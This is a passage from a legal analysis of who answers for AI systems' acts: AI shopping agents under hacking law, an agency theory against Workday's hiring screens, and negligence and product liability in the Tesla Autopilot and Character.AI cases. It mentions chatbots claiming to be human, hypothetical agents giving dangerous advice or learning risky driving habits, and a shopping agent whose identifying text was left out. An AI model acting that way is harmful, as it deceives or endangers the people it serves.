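The outcome therefore depended on the meaning of "accesses". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had held that accessing a computer means entering the system itself or a part of it, such as a file or database. Smith applied that definition and concluded that the user, with the Assistant's help, had entered Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not used the Assistant to enter them. Smith reasoned that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves"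 amount to entry by Perplexity.

The opinion offers little argument for treating entry by the user and entry by Perplexity as alternatives. Two people can enter a building together, and one can enter on another's directions. A user who types "find me a phone charger under $20" has chosen the shop and the purchase, but Perplexity's servers choose the pages and the clicks. Smith's answer is easiest to defend as a narrow reading of the verb, under which only the party whose computer makes the connection enters, regardless of what others contribute.

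The same reasoning is harder to accept for the Californian statute, which covers causing a computer "to be accessed" as well as accessing it. If the user accessed Amazon with directions from Perplexity's servers, Perplexity might still have caused the access. Smith acknowledged that this statute might define access more broadly, but he reached the same result because it too concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and in his view that person was the user.

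### The earlier Facebook case and the users' own position

*Power Ventures* was the main obstacle to the argument that a user's permission is enough. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In a promotion that rewarded users for bringing in friends, it caused messages to be sent within Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. It compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out even though the friend doesn't object to his opening the box.

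Smith wrote that the new case differed "in several respects", but he identified only one. The earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook, and had focused on whether that access was authorised. He accepted that their description implied access by Power. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) distinguishes the cases more concretely, on the ground that Power's own systems caused the messages to be transmitted on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. That would explain why both decisions can stand, and it also means that Perplexity succeeded because of how it had arranged its software.

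The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Smith reasoned that if Perplexity were hacking Amazon, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the offence, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

Treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon may expose the user to liability, because Amazon could argue that the user entered by a means it had forbidden. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could bring CFAA claims against users. The answer depends on whether a customer with a valid password loses authorisation by using forbidden software, and the panel did not rule on authorisation. *Van Buren* suggests that the customer keeps it. In that case a police sergeant looked up a number plate for money, using a database he was entitled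 to search, and the Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a CFAA offence.

### What the ruling left open, and what Amazon did next

Smith expressly limited the holding to access under the anti-hacking statutes, on the facts then before the court. The court did not establish a legal regime for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

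Those facts are provisional because judges hearing an appeal about a preliminary injunction predict who is likely to win from the evidence collected so far. The trial court could find from fuller evidence that the Assistant worked differently, and Smith expressly left open a case in which Perplexity entered Amazon's servers by controlling the Assistant. His interpretation of the CFAA carries more weight because the court published the opinion as precedent for trial judges throughout the circuit.

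On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing en banc, before a larger panel of the court's judges (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

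*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. No court appears to have ruled on this allegation. It matters because the August decision depended on the premise that Perplexity's servers never dealt directly with Amazon's. The panel relied for that premise on the two companies' own descriptions and on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and other outside groups, whose account of the system matched Perplexity's argument.

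The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law.

Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. LinkedIn had trouble using the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban (Ropes & Gray, 2026). However, hiQ was itself bound by the agreement, whereas Amazon's message refers to promises made by its customers, and a customer's promise does not automatically bind the company whose software the customer uses. To hold the developer liable, Amazon might have to show that the developer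 also accepted the terms, or bring a claim in tort. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists tortious interference, which can include inducing someone to break a contract, and trespass to chattels, which is interference with another person's movable property (here, the servers).

### The same assistant on Perplexity's servers

Suppose Perplexity moves the whole browser into its own data centre and shows the user a live picture of it. The user types the same request for a charger and signs in to the same Amazon account. The software reads the same pages and clicks the same buttons to buy it. The only difference is that the requests now reach Amazon from Perplexity's computer.

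This could well change the result under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Perplexity's machines would be communicating directly with Amazon's, so a court could easily find that Perplexity had accessed them. *Power Ventures* would then govern authorisation, and Amazon's refusal would outweigh the customer's consent. A company could become liable under a criminal statute by moving software from one computer to another, without the customer noticing any difference.

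The example is realistic. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) points out that OpenAI described its ChatGPT agent in 2025 as working on its own virtual computer, and concludes that where an agent communicates from cannot be a lasting test of who is accessing a website. For now, Miller (2026) reports in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, the ruling gives developers a strong reason to run their agents through customers' own browsers and devices. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections.

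A test based on location has some merit. Developers can apply it before they build anything, and a court can check the result against technical records. Location also partly indicates who has control, because a company that hosts the browser holds the customer's open session and could keep using it after the customer closes the laptop.

But other cases show that a computer's location is a poor guide to who controls it. Some people shop from a remote desktop, a complete computer that they rent and operate over the internet. Their requests come from the hosting company's building, yet it would be odd to say that the hosting company was shopping. Goldman cites a similar result in copyright law. A cable company let its subscribers record programmes on equipment at its premises, and the court held that the subscribers made the copies because they pressed the button.

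Location can also make a developer's act look like the customer's. If Perplexity secretly had the Assistant collect Amazon's prices for a market report while the customer slept, every request would still come from the customer's computer, but nobody would call that the customer's act. The panel's reservation about control would probably let a court hold Perplexity responsible, but the decision would then rest on control, and the server's location would only be evidence of it. Goldman complains that developers cannot tell how much involvement makes them the actor, because the line is "undefined and currently invisible".

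### Whose errand the software was running

Wu proposes using agency law to draw the line. A court would presume that a company whose AI agent is carrying out a user's task has the same right to enter a website as the user. The website could rebut the presumption by showing that the company used a particular visit for its own purposes. The visit for the charger would therefore be treated as the customer's, wherever the browser runs, and the overnight price survey as Perplexity's.

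Under the proposal, the legal agent would be the company that provides the program, not the program itself. The familiar rules of agency would then apply to the company. An agent has authority to do only what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, Kieran McCarthy had made the related complaint that the trial judge ignored the new feature of the case, software acting as the user's delegated representative.

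Wu finds some support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini maintained software for Oracle's customers and used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer statute, because the customers were entitled to the files. On that view, Amazon too objects only to the method.

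Still, an errand can serve both the customer and Perplexity, for example if the customer asks for a good charger and the agent picks one whose manufacturer pays Perplexity a commission. Agency law would treat this as a possible breach of the agent's duty of loyalty to the customer. It is much less clear that this conflict of interest should make the agent's visit to Amazon hacking. Wu also recognises that the website never sees the customer's instructions, and expects the website's records and the exchange of evidence in litigation to show what the customer asked for. That may work for a price survey involving thousands of pages, but a biased choice of charger would look like an ordinary purchase.

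A principal can also delegate only the rights the principal has. Even if Perplexity was acting for the customer under agency law, it does not follow that Amazon must admit everyone a customer sends. The borrower in the shotgun example was also acting for the friend. Wu responds that the CFAA is concerned with locked gates, and that a customer with a valid password has already passed through the gate. This reading of *Van Buren* is plausible, though the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies can also count as gates.

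### A software vendor as the employers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court applied agency law to the company that supplied the software. Employers use Workday's platform to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

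Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But the statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal trial judge, allowed Mobley's claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, but rejected his alternative theory that it was an employment agency. His complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further. Lin wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws" in the modern era.

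The agent in this theory is Workday, a company with full legal personality, which allegedly used its software to do what the employers had delegated to it. The software's output can then be the act of the company that built it, even though the employers used the software and supplied the jobs and the criteria. Under the theory, the employers also remain legally responsible for their own hiring.

This is very different from the Ninth Circuit's treatment of Perplexity, where the user's involvement was a reason not to attribute the act to the developer. Much of the difference comes from the statutes, since discrimination law expressly covers agents and the CFAA has no provision about them. The statutes also have different purposes. Reading "access" narrowly in the CFAA protects people from prosecution for ordinary browsing. If courts read "agent" narrowly in discrimination law, employers might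 be able to contract out their most sensitive decisions to a business that nobody could sue.

Lin's ruling is more preliminary than the Ninth Circuit's. At that stage a US judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. She did not decide whether Workday was an agent or whether its software discriminated. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, again without deciding either question.

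### An instrument with two people behind it

DeMott holds that agentic AI is an instrument of its developer and its user, extending her earlier position on simpler programs. In Singapore, Seng and Tan similarly treat software as an extension of the person who acts through it. All the rulings here are consistent with treating software as an instrument. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website, the Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool, and in *Mobley* the possible agent was the company, not its program.

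The instrument view is correct but incomplete. It cannot decide a case like Amazon's, because both sides could accept it while disagreeing about whose tool the software was. Amazon said it was Perplexity's, and Perplexity said it was the user's. Seng and Tan's example of a dog that fetches beer on its owner's account has the same limitation if the owner is a kennel that rents the dog out and directs it on the way to the shop. The customer has presumably bought the beer, but if the kennel directs the dog through a neighbour's fence as a short cut, the customer seems the wrong person to blame for the damage.

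Agency law is more helpful here if the developer is treated as the agent. It has rules about who authorised what, and it can hold an agent liable without releasing the principal. But the developer must have agreed to act for the user and under the user's control, and selling someone a program does not always involve such an agreement. A company that sells spreadsheet software, for example, has not agreed to keep its customers' accounts. Perplexity looks much more like a company that has agreed to act for the user, because its servers direct each step of the shopping trip as it happens.

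Courts could also avoid some of the difficulty by specifying which act they mean. "Accessing Amazon" included at least two decisions. The customer decided to shop there, and Perplexity decided to offer the Assistant for use on Amazon after Amazon had refused, and to leave out the text that would have identified it. It makes sense to attribute the purchase to the customer and the concealment to Perplexity, regardless of where the browser runs. The CFAA may not prohibit this kind of concealment, which would be a good reason for Amazon to lose under that statute. But a court hearing a tort or contract claim about the concealment would not have to attribute it to the customer.

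## Fault and defect when an autonomous system causes harm

Attributing a machine's output to a company is not enough to make the company liable for it. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt because it had taken too little care to make its chatbot accurate. People injured by an autonomous system usually sue in negligence, product liability or both, and they have to prove that a product was defective or that a person or company was at fault.

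### What the injured person has to prove

Negligence has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. A driver owes other road users a duty of care, breaches it by driving less carefully than a reasonable person would, and has to pay if the breach causes an injury. Manufacturers and operators of machines owe similar duties. A claimant therefore needs to identify a person or company that was careless, perhaps by releasing software without enough testing or by leaving it unsupervised.

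Product liability depends on the condition of the product. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker did not properly tell users about a danger. In American law, the maker is generally liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every reasonable precaution, so lawyers call the liability strict. Liability for a design defect is often strict mostly in name, because courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the designers took reasonable care.

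Suppose a robot lawnmower cuts the hand of a neighbour who has fallen asleep on the grass. The owner may have been negligent in starting it without looking. If a sensor on that one mower came loose at the factory, the mower has a manufacturing defect. If no mower of that model can detect a hand, and a suitable sensor would have cost a few dollars, the design may be defective. If the mower is safe only on an empty lawn and the manual omits this, the neighbour can claim that the warning was inadequate. A court could decide all of this without asking whether the mower was careless. The same would be true of a mower with more sophisticated software, although the evidence would be harder to gather.

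### An army fighter and a self-driving Bolt

On 18 July 1947, a US Army fighter flying on autopilot at 220 miles per hour struck a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing its pilot and passenger. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds, but he did not realise he had hit another plane until he was back at base. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed held that "those in charge of a plane under robot control" still had a duty to keep watching. He found that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision and awarded a total of just under $20,000.

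The plaintiffs in *Brouse* sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for the negligence of its employees, so the carelessness had to be a human being's. In places Freed wrote figuratively as if the aircraft itself had been careless, describing it as "wholly unmindful of its duty". Freed mentioned no malfunction in the autopilot. *Brouse* therefore supports a rule that switching on an automatic system does not end the operator's duty to watch. The case is less helpful when a vehicle has no operator, or when its maker sells it on the promise that nobody needs to watch.

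Oscar Nilsson's January 2018 complaint against General Motors based a claim on the same figure of speech. Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm Lemberg Law, the Bolt's driver commanded it to change lanes to the left. Nilsson rode forward into the space it had left, and the car "suddenly veered back" and knocked him down. The complaint stated that GM owed Nilsson a duty to have its vehicle obey traffic laws, and that GM breached this duty because the vehicle "drove in such a negligent manner".

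GM said that Nilsson, the motorcyclist, had moved into the lane of its self-driving Bolt before it was safe to do so. Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018) quotes an accident report in which he rode between two vehicles, glanced the side of the Bolt and fell over. Insurance Journal's *GM Settles Suit with Motorcyclist Hit By Autonomous Vehicle in California* (2018) reports that the parties agreed to settle within months. GM admitted no fault, and no judge ruled on the complaint.

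The quoted allegations compare the car's driving with a careful driver's and hold GM responsible for the difference, without identifying anything careless that GM's staff did. GM could not be vicariously liable for the car, because the car is not a person, but a court might have treated the driving as GM's own. That would have extended the law, and the case settled before a court ruled on the question.

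### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

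According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. A human driver who had seen all that and kept going would have been extremely reckless, but in the lawsuit these facts mattered only as evidence about Tesla.

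Angulo and Benavides's estate brought four claims, and Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of them before trial. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the one Tesla had meant to build. They argued that the claim should proceed anyway because experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in developing AI, an argument Bloom called "specious". The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

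The classification matters because a claimant alleging a manufacturing defect does not have to show that a better design was possible. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This has some appeal, since the developer presumably wanted a system that had learned its task properly. But inadequate training data affects every copy of the software, and under the Florida cases Bloom applied, a flaw throughout a product line is a design defect.

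Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. A claimant can also prove a defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs' main complaint was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but it also worked on the two-lane county road where McGee crashed.

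They also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking, and he accepted that driving safely was his responsibility. Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes, so a jury could find that the system's design had encouraged him to rely on it too much.

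The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed independently, because the systems were so entangled. The claim survived because the alleged defects lay in Tesla's decisions about where Autopilot would run and how closely it would monitor the driver. An expert could criticise those decisions without explaining what the software did in the last few seconds. This may help future claimants, since the internal workings of a neural network are often much harder to explain than the decision to release it.

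The warning claim went to the jury too. Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual's warnings appeared clear, but McGee had never read them. That would normally defeat the claim, but a jury could blame Tesla for making the electronic manual hard to use.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and assigned no share to the car. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The $329 million reported in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* is the total before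 the reduction for McGee's share.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that it mattered who was hurt. A bystander shares none of the blame, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee, the driver in this case, had been the claimant, he would have recovered no damages in most states under the same split of fault.

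Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, again arguing that McGee was the sole cause. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

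The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) opposes the verdict, arguing that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It adds that no car of that year would have prevented the crash, and that manufacturers will leave out driver assistance altogether if offering some of it obliges them to offer more.

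The brief is persuasive about braking for obstacles outside the lane, since a car that stops for them may be hit from behind. It is much weaker on where Autopilot could run, because Tesla itself had identified the roads the steering feature was meant for, and federal crash investigators had recommended enforcing such limits well before McGee's crash. Tesla has a better argument on causation, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Still, a driver whose car is not steering itself has a strong reason to look up, and the jury was entitled to give that weight.

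Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one in September 2026 over a fatal crash in California, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). In 2023, a Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the judge had let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, partly because he considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. Unlike the bystanders in Florida, a driver can claim to have believed the advertising. The report also mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving the more advanced Full Self-Driving feature. Settlements like these leave few rulings for other courts to follow.

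### Whether a chatbot app is a product

A conversation with a chatbot, unlike a car, may not count as a product. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became deeply attached to one based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

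Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its app was software and not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app is a product to the extent that the alleged defect arises from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*).

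American courts had made a similar distinction for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like instruments. If publishers were strictly liable for the contents of books, authors would have reason to avoid many useful subjects.

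Design and expression are harder to separate in a chatbot because its design produces its expression. Garcia alleged that the characters imitated hesitation with sounds like "Uhm", showed an ellipsis as if someone were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. The ellipsis is clearly design. A chatbot's claim to be human looks like expression because it is a sentence, but the developer could have trained the system not to make it. Conway's distinction works best if courts ask whether the developer could have changed the feature for all users without having to judge the merits of any particular idea.

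The defendants also relied on free speech. Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but she let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" would qualify.

The judge's ruling on Google could matter for developers whose models run inside other companies' products. Garcia alleged that Google had built the model behind the app and supplied the specialised computing it needed. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a component, though merely publishing technology that somebody else imitated would not have been enough.

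Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

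### Whether the exact behaviour must be foreseeable

Negligence law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not the precise way it came about. Developers can therefore be liable even though they often cannot predict what an AI system will do. If the law required them to foresee the exact behaviour, they would rarely be liable for it, and the least predictable systems would carry the least legal risk.

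In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because a child could foreseeably suffer burns from a lamp, even though nobody would have predicted an explosion.

The result depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the injury came a minute or two later, when the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since both claimants suffered burns.

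Suppose a driverless delivery van learns to follow closely behind ambulances because other traffic moves out of their way. One day an ambulance stops suddenly and the van hits a paramedic. Nobody foresaw that the van would learn to do this, but hitting a person is the most obvious risk of putting a van on the road. If the company carelessly skipped tests of how the van behaves near emergency vehicles, it should not escape liability because the behaviour was new.

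Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. A tenant mentions mould, and the agent recommends mixing two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. The tenant will describe the harm as an injury from bad advice, which is a familiar risk of chatbots, while the landlord will describe it as a chemical poisoning by a calendar tool, which sounds bizarre. A court can partly avoid choosing between these descriptions by asking what precaution a careful landlord would have taken. The landlord could easily have prevented the harm by limiting the agent to appointments, and the reason to do so is that such systems sometimes give bad advice.

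A claimant could also argue that because AI is known to behave unpredictably, anyone who uses it should foresee some harm. This argument is too broad, because if every injury counted as foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing and careful companies would not know what to guard against. But developers learn from incidents, and once a kind of failure is widely known, they can no longer call it unforeseeable.

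Foreseeability alone does not establish negligence, because the defendant must also have failed to take reasonable care. Product liability law uses the term differently. In *Benavides*, the question was whether Tesla could foresee how drivers would use Autopilot, and the plaintiffs pointed to a history of misuse that began years before the crash.

Herbosch disputes the common view that AI's unpredictability prevents plaintiffs from proving causation. He compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts already handle uncertainty about whether a different treatment would have helped. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. A person injured by a carefully built and supervised agent may recover nothing in negligence, so some scholars propose strict or vicarious liability for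 agents.

### "The AI did it autonomously"

A company might argue that the AI was the wrongdoer, as Air Canada seemed to suggest about its chatbot, which would leave the victim with nobody to sue. A more respectable argument is that the AI's decision broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the harm. Courts sometimes reason this way about people. A builder who leaves a ladder against a house is usually not liable for what a burglar steals, because the burglar chose to steal and can be held responsible for it. Software that the defendant set running is more like a dog let off its lead in a field of sheep. The owner is not excused just because the dog acts on its own.

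California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the statute preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

The delivery company may argue that it tested the van thoroughly around emergency vehicles and that the van never followed ambulances in those tests. This defence concerns the company's care, and the claimant can still try to show that the testing was poor. The company cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the van decided by itself to follow ambulances. The same evidence could support both arguments, so judges will have to watch for defendants who blame the van's decision while claiming to argue about their own care.

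The statute does not create liability, so a Californian claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect. It would have made little difference in *Benavides*, where Tesla blamed the driver and did not claim that its software had acted independently. It is probably most useful for discouraging a bad argument that might otherwise impress a jury, especially as AI agents become more capable.

The European Union has changed its law more. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. When courts decide whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On that approach, the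 van's unexpected behaviour would count against its manufacturer.

The directive also makes the case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Those rules would have helped with the question of whether Autopilot had suppressed the brake, which Cummings could not answer.

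Under the directive, a manufacturer owes an injured person just as much even if a third party helped cause the accident. In a case like *Benavides*, McGee's 67% share of the fault would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims, although Tesla could have sought a contribution from him. Tesla might still have paid much less overall, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

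In most member states, manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is stricter than showing that the company itself acted reasonably, because it depends on what anyone could have known. The defence is in tension with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to decide how far knowing that a system may behave unexpectedly makes a specific unexpected behaviour discoverable.

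The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property and data, with exceptions for business use, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so European courts may face the same difficulty as Conway in separating an app from its output. The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and others who supply the product. A company that only uses an AI agent remains subject to national negligence law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier.

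### Comparing the machine with a careful human driver

Nilsson's complaint implied the simpler test of whether the car drove as well as a careful person would have. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who represented Thaler, defended a version of this test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He proposed that once a machine is safer than the people it replaces, courts should judge its acts by the standard of negligence instead of holding its manufacturer strictly liable. The manufacturer would still pay if the machine fell short of that standard. Abbott wanted to encourage companies to automate dangerous work, and he expected courts to eventually judge people by the standard of machines.

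The human-driver test would be easier for victims to use. Florida requires expert evidence to prove a design defect, and the experts in *Benavides* had to analyse crash data and driver monitoring. That is too expensive for a claim over a dented door. Under the human-driver test, a cyclist could show that the car ran a red light without having to prove why. The cyclist would also have the same rights whether a person or a computer was driving, which seems fair because the injury is the same.

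One objection to applying a human standard of care is that machines and people make different mistakes. A driverless car might avoid a hundred collisions that tired humans would have caused, then stop for a shadow, which no human would do. The manufacturer would be liable for any harm caused by that stop and get no credit for the collisions avoided. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the law treats people the same way, and a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for harm from one careless operation.

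The human standard can also be too lenient. A car that monitors every direction at once and never gets tired should avoid some crashes that no careful human could. If an inexpensive software change would have prevented such a crash, the design might be defective under product liability law even though the car met the human standard. The two tests therefore work better together. Driving worse than a careful person could be enough to establish a defect, but a car that drives as well as one could still be found defective.

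The standard also needs a rule about who pays, because a finding that the car drove badly does not identify a defendant. Making the manufacturer pay automatically would be simple for a vehicle with no passenger controls. It would be much harder for McGee's Tesla, because McGee was pressing the accelerator while the software steered. A court would first have to decide whether he or the software was driving. That question did not have to be answered in *Benavides*, because McGee's conduct and Tesla's were examined separately.

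This approach suits driving unusually well because traffic rules and a century of accident cases have made it fairly clear what careful driving requires. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers" as a benchmark for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves, though not for deciding claims. Other systems have no such obvious comparison. A companion chatbot might resemble a friend, a therapist or an actor, and the law expects very different things of each.

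## Whose knowledge and intent count

Negligence and product liability cases seldom depend on what anyone was thinking, but some other legal claims do. A party can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the other side knew it was making a mistake. A public figure in the US who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Hacking is generally a crime only if it was intentional. When software performed the act, judges look for a person who had the relevant knowledge or intent, and sometimes there isn't one.

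### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where customers could swap one cryptocurrency for another, such as ether for bitcoin. Quoine also traded on the exchange itself, using a program called the Quoter, which collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place standing orders to buy and sell. Its chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of the trades of this kind on its exchange.

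On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its Quoter program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Error notifications were off, so nobody was alerted. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the existing orders. By the night of 19 April so few remained that the exchange's software wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, as unable to repay. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

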